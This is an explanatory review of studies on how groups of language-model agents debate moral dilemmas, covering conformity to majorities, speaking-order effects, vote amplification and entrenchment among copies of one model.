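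Wang and Koch argue that the number of agents holding a view is no evidence for it, which is nearly right for copies of one model but too strong for independent judges. Their experiment also can't fully isolate the effect of headcount, because each added opponent brought another argument. It does show that models respond differently to the number of opponents. The two weaker models lost confidence steadily as opponents were added. The five stronger models held their position against two opponents as long as they had one ally, and three of them were more confident then than when all three peers supported them. Under unanimous opposition, the weaker models abandoned their answer in 91.5% of trials and the stronger ones in 41.5%. Newer models are not always firmer, though. GPT-5.4 lost 0.38 of its original probability against a united group, about as much as the two weaker models.

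Ideally, an agent would give way only when the majority is right. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that this is hard to arrange because a change of answer does harm exactly when the first answer was correct, so filtering out harmful changes requires knowing which answers were correct. Most moral statements have no established correct answer.

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may still retain its earlier reasoning. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activity of four models as the models stated a majority's answer. In all four, the researchers could often still detect an intermediate premise that had led to the agent's original answer. Unanimous ratings may therefore overstate how far the agents agree.

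### Five models on the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 such dilemmas to a group of five different models: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek. Each model first voted privately and explained its vote. If the votes differed, the models read one another's reasons and debated for up to five rounds. The study had no same-model groups, so it cannot show what mixing models adds, but the private votes let readers distinguish prior agreement from agreement produced by discussion.

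The five models agreed from the start on 364 dilemmas. Discussion settled 583 of the other 636, for a total of 947. The early agreement was concentrated in certain subjects. It covered about 63% of the dilemmas that set more lives against fewer, but only 21% of those about age. (The paper gives lower figures because it treats each subject's share of the 364 as a rate of agreement.)

Todorov and colleagues then measured how much each of nine attributes, such as being human rather than an animal, changed the chance of being spared, and compared the results with the public's choices. The average gap from the public's choices was 0.209 for the private votes and rose to 0.315 for the group decisions after discussion. The researchers attribute the wider gap to the debate pushing the models towards simple rules, such as always saving humans.

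Much of the increase may come from combining the votes rather than from discussion. In the models' private votes, being human raised the chance of being spared by between 0.14 (Llama) and 1.00 (Grok), with an average of 0.61, very close to the public's figure of just under 0.6. A group decision does not average votes in this way. If five agents each independently spare the humans 80% of the time, a simple majority vote spares them 94% of the time, even without discussion. Todorov and colleagues did not compare the final decisions with a majority of the private votes, which would have separated the effect of combining votes from that of discussion.

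Comparing each model with itself makes the change look much smaller. The average gap for a single model rose from 0.277 to 0.313. Qwen moved much further from human preferences, Grok moved slightly further, and the other three moved closer or hardly changed.

Even this rise may be too large, because the figures for obeying the law seem to have the wrong sign. By these figures, four models preferred to spare people who crossed on red, and only Qwen favoured those who crossed on green. But in both discussions that Todorov and colleagues published, the first votes were the other way round. Reversing the sign would cut the average rise for a single model from 0.036 to about 0.01 but leave the group's rise at 0.106. The public's choices are also an odd standard for a group, since people made them alone. Todorov and colleagues accept this, and do not claim that the groups' decisions were morally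 worse.

The loss of variety in verdicts is much clearer. After discussion, the effect of being human was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all five models. Agents that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing their vote. The aim of reaching consensus explains part of this, because a group split four to one needs only one agent to change its vote. An agent can also switch because it has reconsidered rather than conformed, a distinction central to *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026).

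In one of the published discussions, the car must hit either three children crossing on red or three elderly people crossing on green. Four models chose to hit the children, mainly because the children had broken the law. Qwen disagreed, and argued in the next round that children are less responsible for their actions and have longer futures ahead of them. Llama called this "compelling" but stayed with the majority. Qwen then switched. In its explanation, it first noted that most agents had converged on the other option, then repeated their arguments about fairness and accountability. It no longer mentioned that children are less responsible for their actions.

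In the other discussion, the group never agreed. Qwen argued that the car should protect a woman crossing legally, yet voted for the option that killed her. It also said that the car should not actively swerve into someone. Llama adopted this argument and changed its vote, and DeepSeek followed a round later, while Qwen corrected itself and joined the other side. Qwen's apparent slip had given the others a new argument, which split the initial four-to-one majority.

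## Three models debating everyday conflicts

In the Moral Machine debates, all five models voted before reading one another's reasons, whereas the agents in many other groups speak in turn. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tested both procedures on one set of dilemmas in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (now titled *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*). Most experiments keep the procedure fixed and vary the models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the models, as Zargari Marandi (2026) points out in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, reversing the speaking order of two models changed how often they agreed immediately by more than replacing one of them did.

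### Two ways to run a debate

The dilemmas come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask who is to blame. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from early 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training, and used 1,000 on which commenters disagreed strongly. The debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all old models by late 2026. For each post, an agent chose one of five verdicts (the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information) and explained it in at most two paragraphs.

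In the synchronous protocol, two agents answer at the same time. If their verdicts differ, each reads the other's answer and they reply simultaneously, for up to four rounds. In the round-robin protocol, the agents answer in a fixed order and read all earlier responses, even in the first round. Agents had instructions to make the correct verdict their first priority and not to switch to a wrong one just to reach consensus.

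Both protocols end a debate as soon as the verdicts match, even if the reasons differ. One published debate is about a 17-year-old who resents the half-sister and niece his father only recently learned about. Claude and GPT both blamed him in the first round, so neither read the other's explanation. The synchronous debates therefore show how discussion changes the models' reasons only in cases where their first verdicts differed.

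### Readiness to change a verdict

These are the results of the synchronous debates.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.)

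The rates of change are shares of all 1,000 posts, including those on which the pair agreed from the start. The difference between models is larger among the posts on which they initially disagreed. Claude changed its verdict in 83% of its disagreements with GPT, while GPT changed in 9%. Of the 464 posts on which GPT and Gemini disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict on 412 and GPT on six.

GPT and Gemini settled 290 of those disagreements. Since GPT changed its verdict only six times, at least 284 (98%) ended with GPT's opening verdict. The same calculation for Claude and GPT gives at least 214 of 245 (87%). Mixing the models produced disagreement on a third to a half of the posts, but when the models resolved it, they usually settled on GPT's opening verdict. Gemini also changed its verdict in at least 122 debates that never reached agreement, so it often gave up its first position without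 adopting GPT's.

Other experiments also suggest that the listener matters more than the speaker. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven open-weight models label texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. Each model then read another agent's opposite label and explanation, and decided again. On a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1, average influence varied more across listening models (standard deviation 0.19) than across the models that wrote the explanations (0.10). Gemma 27B had an average score of 0.89 as a listener, even though it gave the same label in all ten repetitions for 98% of the sarcasm texts.

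It is harder to predict which model will prevail. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that the consensus follows the stronger model when agents differ, but in Laustsen's experiments, larger models were not consistently better at persuading other models.

### The values in the explanations

To compare the agents' reasons, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy, honest communication and child welfare. They adapted the list from a catalogue that Anthropic's researchers had compiled from conversations with Claude. They told Gemini to label only the values an agent used to decide who was at fault, not those it mentioned in replying to the other agent.

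The similarity of two explanations is the number of values they share divided by the number of distinct values across both (the Jaccard index). Two explanations with five values each score 0.25 (2/8) if they share two values and 0.43 (3/7) if they share three. Average similarity was 0.25 to 0.30 when the verdicts differed and 0.40 to 0.48 when they matched. At five values per explanation, agents that agreed on the verdict therefore shared about three values, roughly one more than agents that disagreed, and still differed on about two.

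GPT appealed more to personal autonomy and direct communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathy and dialogue. These are differences of degree. When Claude and GPT debated each other, "empathy and understanding" appeared in 30% of Claude's messages and 26% of GPT's.

In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the similarity of the agents' values rose by 30 to 60% between the first and last rounds. In debates that never reached consensus, it rose by only 6 to 17%. Of these smaller rises, only the one between Gemini and GPT was statistically significant, and only weakly. Reading the other agent's arguments did little to align the agents' reasons unless they also came to agree on a verdict.

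The transcripts can't show whether an agent's reasons or its verdict changed first, because each message contains both. An agent might give autonomy more weight and so change its verdict, or it might adopt the other agent's verdict and then look for reasons that fit. For example, autonomy is an obvious defence for someone who has already decided that a poster was right to refuse a family visit.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also looked for "inherited" values, which an agent cites after changing its verdict and which its opponent, but not the agent itself, had used in the first round. Claude and Gemini often inherited values of personal liberty from GPT. GPT most often inherited empathy and understanding, but it changed its verdict in only 31 debates with Claude, and its six changes against Gemini were too few to show a significant pattern. The researchers treat inherited values as the most convincing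 ones. However, an opponent that often mentions autonomy gives other agents more chances to inherit it, whether or not the argument is persuasive.

These results show how a mixed group can lose the variety it starts with. GPT and Gemini begin with somewhat different values, but GPT rarely changes its verdict, and Gemini adopts that verdict and some of GPT's reasons for it. The loss is partial because the average similarity stays below 0.5 even when the agents agree.

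### Answering in turn

Claude and GPT agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of posts when Claude spoke first, about 40% when GPT spoke first, and 66% in synchronous debates, where they answered at the same time. Reversing the speaking order therefore changed first-round agreement by about 50 percentage points, while replacing GPT with Gemini as Claude's partner in the synchronous debates changed it by about 13.

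GPT agreed with Claude far more often after reading Claude's answer than without seeing it, while Claude agreed with GPT less often after reading GPT's answer. The study doesn't explain Claude's behaviour. Influence also backfired in Laustsen's experiments. In about 7 to 15% of cases, depending on the task, a model favoured its own label more strongly after reading the opposite one.

To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one statistical model to all the debates. It estimates how much each of three factors multiplies the odds that an agent gives a particular verdict, after adjusting for the agent's usual preferences and the dilemma.

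| Model | It gave this verdict in the last round | Another agent gave it in an earlier round | Another agent has just given it in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

Suppose each model would otherwise give a particular verdict 20% of the time. If the previous speaker gave that verdict, the probability rises to 68% for GPT and 57% for Gemini, but only to 21% for Claude.

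The middle column is less convincing, because an odds ratio of 1.01 means that verdicts from earlier rounds had almost no effect on Gemini, yet Gemini changed its verdict in 89% of its disagreements with GPT. The adjustment for each dilemma may hide some of the effect of earlier verdicts, because a verdict that wins a debate also looks like one that the dilemma itself makes more likely.

GPT seems to stick to its own verdict in the synchronous protocol but follow other agents in the other protocol. Both results could arise because GPT readily adopts another agent's verdict before it has given its own, then keeps whatever verdict it has given. In the synchronous protocol, it always gives a verdict before reading any others, so it never has the chance to adopt one first.

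This makes agreement between agents that speak in turn easy to misread. Claude and GPT disagreed on 34% of posts when they answered independently, but on only about 10% when GPT answered second. About 70% of the disagreement was therefore gone by GPT's first answer, along with any reasons GPT would have given for a different verdict. Someone who read only the transcript could wrongly conclude that the two models would have agreed on those posts independently.

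When all three models spoke in turn, nearly every debate ended in consensus, even though the posts had divided human commenters. When Claude spoke first, the group agreed in the first round about 90% of the time. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, the group blamed the other party in over 70% of dilemmas. GPT alone gives that verdict about 76% of the time, so the others seem to have mostly accepted its opening view. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

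Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured the effect of speaking order more cleanly by using the same models and exam questions throughout. They put one stronger model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. When the two sides started with different answers and the group chose one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable recovered about 10 of the 21 percentage points it lost by speaking last. In moral debates, there is usually no way to tell which agent should speak first.

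### A trip to Disneyland

In one published debate, Gemini, Claude and GPT, answering in that order, reached the same verdict and gave the same kind of reason. A 28-year-old British man writes that his girlfriend insists on a trip to Disneyland in Florida and calls it a dealbreaker. He does not want to go, and wants to keep his savings for a new house.

Gemini blamed the girlfriend, arguing that the man had no obligation to pay for a holiday he didn't want and that she was trying to force him into it. Claude blamed neither of them, because they had different priorities. GPT began by agreeing with Claude, and added that either partner may have wishes that are not negotiable. Claude's answer may have swayed GPT, which chooses "neither" for only 8 or 9% of posts when it works alone, but this may also be one of those posts.

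In the second round, Gemini kept its verdict and argued that the girlfriend was holding the relationship "hostage". Claude replied that she wasn't forcing the man to go, only telling him how much the trip mattered to her. GPT again sided with Claude.

Gemini then blamed both partners. It accepted that the girlfriend was entitled to her priorities, but argued that the man could have looked for a compromise, such as a later trip. Gemini raised this new argument only because it was under pressure to change its position. Claude replied that people can't always compromise on fundamental values, and GPT replied that the man's reluctance was reasonable given the cost.

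In the fourth and final round, Gemini said it was "reverting" to blaming neither partner, though it had not given that verdict before. All three agents now argued that two honest people wanted incompatible things. None repeated the earlier objection to ultimatums or the suggestion of a compromise. The other agents had answered both, so Gemini may have changed its mind for good reasons, but it was also outnumbered two to one throughout.

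### Changes to the prompt and the models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen reran the synchronous debates with instructions that made consensus as important as correctness. GPT changed its verdict about five times as often as before against Claude (roughly 15% of posts) and 18 times as often against Gemini (roughly 11%). It still changed its verdict less often than the other two models. They also tried an adversarial version of the prompt. The table gives the share of debates that never reached agreement.

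| Pair | Original prompt | Consensus equally important | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

The researchers conclude that stressing consensus did not raise agreement substantially overall, but it cut failures to agree by more than half when GPT was paired with Gemini. It did not help the pair of Claude and Gemini, which both changed their verdicts readily to begin with. When two agents reply at the same time, both can give way and swap positions, so a stubborn agent can make consensus easier to reach. For example, if each agent adopts the other's verdict with a probability of 0.7, they swap 49% of the time and agree 42% of the time. If one never moves and the other still switches with a probability of 0.7, they agree 70% of the time.

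Instructions also changed the reasons the agents gave. When the prompt told them to emphasize empathy and understanding, the share of GPT's messages citing that value rose from 26% to 49% in debates with Claude, while Claude's share rose from 30% to 40%. At least for this value, changing the instructions had a larger effect than the choice between the two models.

Gemini's verdicts depended on the prompt. When it evaluated posts alone, with a shorter prompt, it blamed the other party in about 27% of posts and both parties in about 25%. In the first round of a synchronous debate, before it had read anything from another agent, it blamed the other party in about 51% and both parties in about 7%. Its verdicts under the two prompts matched on only 54% of posts, no more often than it agreed with GPT in the first round. The differences between the three models' opening verdicts therefore come partly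 from the debate prompt.

Further debates paired the main models with two sizes of Llama 3.1 and with DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek blamed the other party in about 91% of posts, whichever model it faced. GPT gave that verdict in at least 79% of its opening answers, so the two must have given the same verdict on at least about 70% of posts. Adding another company's model to a group does not guarantee much disagreement.

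### No debates between copies

Sachdeva and van Nuenen did not run same-model pairs, so their study can show that mixed groups converge, but not whether copies of one model would converge more or less, or start with a narrower set of values.

The solo runs suggest that mixing models increases disagreement at the start. GPT's opening verdicts in debates matched its solo verdicts on 85 to 87% of posts, and Claude's matched on 71 to 78%, despite the different prompts. Two different models gave the same opening verdict on only about 50 to 66%. The later rounds are harder to predict. Two copies of GPT would seldom disagree, but if both kept to their opening verdicts, their few disagreements might persist more often than those between GPT and Gemini.

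Laustsen and colleagues did test copies of the same model, and found that mixing affected models differently. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was 17 to 79% less open to influence from other models than from a copy of itself, depending on the task, while Llama 70B was 13 to 27% more open to other models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* made the same comparison with seven models and 20 controversial topics. Debates between copies moved towards an endpoint typical of the model rather than the topic, and mixed debates usually ended between the models' typical endpoints. Both studies come closer to the missing comparison, but the first concerns labels for short texts, and the second tracks the general character and stance of a conversation rather than the range of its moral arguments.

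Sachdeva and van Nuenen could fill part of this gap with data they already have. GPT judged the same 1,000 posts independently at the start of two sets of synchronous debates, one with Claude and one with Gemini. Comparing its two explanations of each post would show how much the values of two copies overlap before any discussion. The same could be done for Claude and for Gemini.

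## How discussion between copies of one model reinforces their first view

Sachdeva and van Nuenen did not pair any model with a copy of itself in their debates. Researchers who have studied groups of copies mostly used exam questions, arithmetic and games, because a known answer lets them tell a correction from a new mistake. Their work suggests several ways copies can strengthen a view they already share, including one that works without any discussion.

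### Voting exaggerates a shared leaning

Suppose each of five copies independently picks option X with a probability of 0.6. X wins the vote if three, four or five of them pick it:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The group therefore chooses X 68% of the time, although each copy does so only 60% of the time. If each copy picks X 40% of the time, the group chooses it 32% of the time. Larger groups exaggerate the leaning further. When each copy picks X 60% of the time, X wins about 85% of votes among 25 copies and 98% among 101.

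In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove a similar result for more than two options. With enough voters, the option a model is most likely to choose wins almost every vote, even if the model chooses it well under half the time. They state the result for the correct answer, which they assume is also the most likely one, but the proof works for whichever answer is most likely. Voting therefore magnifies a common mistake or a moral preference in the same way.

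This helps explain how public housing won 23 of the AI Council's 25 single-model panels with, on average, fewer than five votes out of seven. Mixing models doesn't necessarily prevent it. If five different models pick X with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, their average is again 0.6, and X wins 70% of the time. Mixing models weakens the effect only if their leanings roughly cancel out.

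Voting doesn't change any agent's reasons, but the reasons for other answers are lost if the group then publishes only the winning answer and the case for it.

### Repetition that counts as evidence

The theoretical argument that similar agents form an echo chamber goes back to Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024). They treat an agent as inferring a hidden "concept" behind a question and then answering from it. For a moral question, the concept might be that the case is about fairness. Each message the agent reads changes how likely it finds each concept:

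weight after reading ∝ weight before × P(message 1 | concept) × … × P(message n | concept)

Suppose a message is twice as likely if the case is about fairness as if it is about harm. Reading one such message doubles the odds in favour of fairness. An agent that reads five and treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 2⁵, or 32, but messages from five copies of one model are not independent.

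Estornell and Liu derive three results from this. As the number of identical agents grows, the probability that a round of debate changes which concept they find most likely approaches zero. If enough messages express the same concept, they outweigh the other messages and even the question. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate. The results for large numbers don't show how strong the effect is among five agents. The proofs also assume that once an agent has settled on a concept, its answer depends only on that concept and not on the wording of the question or the messages. This may not be true of real models.

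To test this idea, researchers showed models 11 responses and varied how many gave the same randomly chosen answer. The models repeated that answer more often as the majority giving it grew. Because the answer was chosen at random, its correctness can't explain this. The effect shrank when the researchers passed on only the five most dissimilar responses.

### Entrenchment in pairs

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in Fibonacci Nim, a game in which players remove objects from a pile and may take at most twice as many as their opponent just took. The best move can be calculated, so the researchers could check whether a popular move was also a good one. They sampled 20 answers per position to estimate how often a model chose each move, then had copies of the model debate for three rounds. Moves that the model initially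 chose more than half the time became more common, whether they were good or bad.

Samples of 20 are noisy, but noise is unlikely to have produced this pattern, because moves that landed above 50% by luck should have had lower shares in the second measurement.

Oh and colleagues explain the rise with a model of two debating agents. Let p₀ be the share of answers that favour a move before the debate, and pₜ the share after t rounds. Then

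pₜ₊₁ = pₜ² + 2pₜ(1 − pₜ)p₀.

The first term is the probability that both agents already favour the move. The second is the probability that only one does, multiplied by the probability that this agent prevails. In the model, the probability of prevailing equals the move's original popularity, regardless of the quality of the argument.

| Share at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
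|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 31% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 69% | 74% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

With enough rounds of debate, an answer's share approaches 100% if it starts above half and zero if it starts below half. This is the basis for the claim that debate cannot bring a group to the correct answer when that answer starts with less than half.

The formula makes the claim look more secure than it is. Oh and colleagues' main evidence concerns moves that started above half, and the formula doesn't work when there are more than two options. Shares of 40%, 30% and 30% would become 35%, 22% and 22% after one round, which add up to less than 80%. If two disagreeing agents chose between their answers in proportion to each answer's popularity, the 40% option would rise to 43%. A correct answer could then start below half and still win if the wrong answers split the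 rest.

The fit to the data is also weaker evidence than it appears. Oh and colleagues report an average residual of −2.5%, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The first round of the formula also gives the same result as a majority vote among three independent copies, which X would win with probability p²(3 − 2p), or 0.648 when p is 0.6. Three rounds have about the same effect as a vote among nine. The data could therefore fit the formula even if the agents were only taking a majority vote.

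### Why average accuracy may not change

Choi and colleagues use a different model of how agents learn and reach a different conclusion. In their model, an agent's belief is like a bag of balls. If the bag holds six balls for X and four for Y, the agent answers X 60% of the time. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has read, including its own.

On average, five identical agents will give three answers for X and two for Y, so each bag is expected to hold nine X balls out of 15, which is still 60%. But a particular group can drift. If all five answer X, the share rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%, and the next round starts from there. If all five answer Y, it falls to 40%. These movements cancel out when averaged over many groups, and mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Debate among such agents can therefore move an individual group toward X or Y, but it doesn't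 change their expected accuracy.

The experimental results are roughly consistent with this. When five copies of a small model debated questions from seven benchmarks, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for a simple vote without debate. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

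Arithmetic is an exception, because debate seems to have made the agents less accurate. A vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B was right 99% of the time before debate and 67% of the time after three rounds. In the best case, where all five agents were right whenever the majority was and two were right whenever it was wrong, their average accuracy after debate would be 80%, just under the 81% of a single agent, and the true average was probably lower.

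Choi's and Oh's models can both be right about the averages they describe. Suppose an AI model answers correctly 60% of the time on half the questions in a test and 40% of the time on the other half. By Oh's formula, three rounds of debate would move these figures to 74% and 26%, leaving the average at 50%. So debate can entrench the model's first view on every question without changing its accuracy over the whole test. But on a test where the model is usually right, entrenchment should raise the average, and Choi and colleagues mostly didn't find such a rise.

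*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim et al., 2026) compares the martingale result with a rival theory in which debate improves accuracy, but which requires at least one agent to begin with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. The martingale result requires each agent's beliefs to match the average of those it reads, a condition that groups of copies meet almost automatically.

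Choi and colleagues also improved debate by requiring agents to keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%. The rule helps because the majority on these tests is usually right. On a moral question, the same rule would preserve whatever view was most common at the start.

### Second thoughts, other agents' answers and their reasons

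An agent may change its answer simply because someone asks it to think again. To measure this, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. This gave 5,200 cases, each consisting of one copy's answer to one question. Each copy then reconsidered its answer in three parallel runs. In one it saw nothing from the other copies, in another it saw their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasons.

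| Agent's behaviour | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer without seeing the others' | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held firm alone, but adopted another agent's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted another agent's answer only after seeing the reasons too | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Excluding the 143 mixed cases, reconsidering alone accounts for 57% of the changes, seeing other agents' answers for 28% and seeing their reasons for 14%. This classification favours reconsidering alone, because an agent that changed in all three runs is counted only in that category. Of the 2,436 agents that changed after seeing the others' answers, 1,342 also changed when they reconsidered alone, but the others' answers might have swayed some of those 1,342 even if they wouldn't have changed alone.

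How often a model changes its answer when asked a second time also depends on the instructions. In a test on 198 science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate depends even more on the model. On the disputed exam questions, without seeing other agents' answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer in 12% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74%. Seeing other agents' answers lowered Qwen3-Plus's rate to 48%.

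Support from others made a large difference among GPT-4o agents that held firm alone. The table shows how often agents gave up a correct answer for another agent's wrong one.

| Other agents giving the same correct answer | After seeing answers | After seeing answers and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 68% | 96% |
| 1 of 4 | 42% | 61% |
| 2 of 4 | 22% | 25% |
| 3 of 4 | 6% | 7% |

Seeing other agents' reasons made isolated agents much more likely to give in but had almost no effect on agents with three allies. Exchanging arguments increased the larger group's advantage, much as Estornell and Liu's theory would predict. The pattern was similar when wrong agents gave in to correct ones, so the effect was not harmful in itself.

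A further experiment bears on the rival theory that one good response can improve a group's answers. The researchers showed four answers, without reasons, to agents that had started with a wrong answer. One correct answer among the four helped only a little, raising the share of agents that ended up correct to 14%, from 6% when none of the four was correct. Two correct answers raised it to 61% and three to 89%.

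GPT-4o could also be swayed by text that only looked like reasoning. In cases the researchers had picked because the model seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a single peer's wrong answer 65% of the time when the peer only asserted that the answer was correct. This rose to 78% when the peer's message included generic text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing, and to 87% when it included a plausible wrong explanation. The generic text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the wrong answer, so not all models have this weakness.

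Seeing the other agents' answers and reasons did not make the majority more accurate overall than reconsidering alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.2% of the time at the start and 77.4% of the time after the agents reconsidered, with or without this exchange. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 wrong majority answers but made another 107 wrong. This balance is expected from the martingale result, although the 107 corrections also show that discussion can sometimes win a majority for a correct answer that lacked one.

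### The effect of a message inside the model

In *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a message changes the agent that reads it. As a model reads, it computes lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers recorded some of these activations just after an agent read a message. They then ran the agent again with the message removed or its words shuffled, and inserted the recorded activations.

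In two small models answering questions about Wikipedia passages, inserting activations from the original message reproduced more than 96% of the answer changes that the message had caused. Activations from a different message reproduced only 41% in one model and 55% in the other. The agent therefore responds to something specific in the message, not just to the fact that another agent has written.

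The useful finding is that a limited selection of the model's activations is enough to reproduce a message's effect on an answer. Some set of activations was bound to do so, because a message can affect an answer only through them. Researchers can use this to check what a particular message did without relying on the agent's own explanation. The method worked both for messages that corrected an error and for messages that reinforced one the agents already shared. It doesn't reveal a separate mechanism for echo chambers, and it can't show whether the agent was persuaded by a reason or followed the majority.

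### Preferences that no single agent had

A vote among agents with no leaning stays at 50% however many of them take part, but interaction can move such a group away from 50%. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found this using a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. At each step, two random members of a population each choose one of two words at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters and know nothing about the rest of the population.

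All agents in a population ran on the same model. Each agent chose between two words and remembered up to five encounters, which allowed 1,365 possible memories. This was few enough for the researchers to record how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory. They checked that simulations based on these probabilities closely matched the results from real agents, then simulated large populations the same way.

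GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet its populations tended to settle on "African", and more reliably as they grew.

| Agents | Populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

An agent with no initial preference may still react unevenly to experience. For example, it might switch to "African" after a failed match slightly more often than it switches to "White". In a small population, whichever word gets ahead by chance usually takes over before this imbalance has much effect. In a large population, chance differences average out, so the imbalance decides which word takes over.

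Adding agents has a large effect at some population sizes and little at others. Going from 10 agents to 100 added 26 percentage points, while going from 100 to 1,000 added only two. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Tests of single agents or small groups can miss such effects.

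However, conventions differ from arguments. The agents earn points for matching, and either word would serve equally well, so the fact that others use a word is a good reason to use it, as with driving on the left. But the claim that a manufacturer owes compensation to a crash victim gains no support merely because more agents repeat it. Flint and colleagues also ran a version in which agents briefly justified their words, and the agents again developed collective preferences, which were stronger in larger populations. Even then, only agreement was at stake in the choice they were justifying.

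The difference narrows when the instructions for a moral discussion reward agreement. For example, Keshmirian's agents had to seek consensus, and the Moral Machine groups had the same aim. Such agents are partly playing a coordination game, which gives them a reason to go along with what the others already say.

### Which steps carry over to moral questions

The arithmetic of voting applies equally to normative questions, because it doesn't depend on whether a correct answer exists. If five copies each lean slightly towards one verdict, the group will lean towards it more strongly.

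Estornell and Liu's account of repetition could also apply to moral arguments, with principles such as fairness or harm in place of their concepts. If so, the most common theme would displace the others as copies read one another's messages. But their experiments measured answers, not themes. Oh's threshold of one half probably wouldn't hold for moral questions, because they usually invite more than two arguments, and agents can combine them.

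Normative questions have no answer key, so the result about unchanged accuracy doesn't apply to them directly, but researchers could test a counterpart. If agents weigh one another's arguments in the way Choi and colleagues assume, discussion will make members of a group more alike without changing how common each theme is across many groups. If discussion instead entrenches the model's first view, the theme the model already produced most often would become more common across the groups. Researchers could not tell these two outcomes apart from a single transcript.

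Copies presumably change their minds on moral questions too, but the 37% for GPT-4o comes from exam questions chosen because the copies disagreed. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that newer models changed their answers much less often on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra ended a debate with a different option from their first in only 2.5 to 6.2% of comparisons. The rate was about the same in groups of models from different companies (2.2 to 7.0%), but varied more in groups of three different GPT-5.6 models (1.5 to 12.4%). Copies did express more agreement with each other. Without instructions about tone, they strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 87 to 92% of replies, compared with 65 to 67% in groups of models from different companies.

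Qian's data also suggest that much of the entrenchment may happen before the models exchange any arguments. Qian could read the probability of each option for two open-weight models in the mixed pairs. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of the option it went on to choose was 46% before it answered and 93% once its answer was part of the conversation. Further debate hardly changed that figure. For the other model, Inkling, the probability rose from 78% to 99%. Some of this rise may come from the method, because the models reasoned before choosing their answers, but reasoning was switched off when Qian measured the probabilities.

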